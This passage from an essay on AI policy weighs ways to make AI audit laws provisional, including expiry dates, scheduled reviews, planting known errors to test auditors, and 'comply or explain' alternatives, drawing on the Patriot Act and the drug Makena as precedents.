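A legislature can make a requirement provisional by giving it an expiry date, so that it lapses unless renewed. Supporters then have to make the case for keeping it. But legislatures may renew rules without much thought or let useful ones lapse through deadlock. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 when politicians could not agree on terms. Developers could also withhold data until an audit law expired, but the law could prevent this by automatically extending the duty for any developer that had not supplied the data.

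With a scheduled review, the rule stays in force until someone decides to change it. This suits cheap rules that could be dangerous to lose, while an expiry date suits expensive ones. But reviews can be slow to take effect. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence and on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law could shorten such delays by stating in advance which results would end or change the requirement. The reviewers should also be independent of whoever proposed the rule, given what happened with the four-hour rule.

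Reviewers of audits would have few cases to learn from. Auditing five developers each year for three years would produce 15 audits. If none found a serious problem, the true rate of such findings could still be as high as about 18 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. Reviewers also wouldn't know whether the developers had no problems or the auditors had missed them. A regulator could learn more by arranging with developers to plant known errors in copies of their test records. Planting ten errors in each audit would give reviewers 150 chances to see what auditors catch, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

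A legislature can also let developers use an alternative to a required practice if they publish their reasons. Companies listed in Britain have long followed a similar rule for corporate governance, known as "comply or explain". An AI developer might replace the annual audit with outside evaluators who work permanently inside the company, and the regulator could then compare the two methods. But investors who dislike a company's explanation can sell their shares, while people exposed to a dangerous model have no similar way to protect themselves. The regulator would therefore need the power to reject an alternative, and the developer would have to continue the audits until the regulator accepted the replacement.
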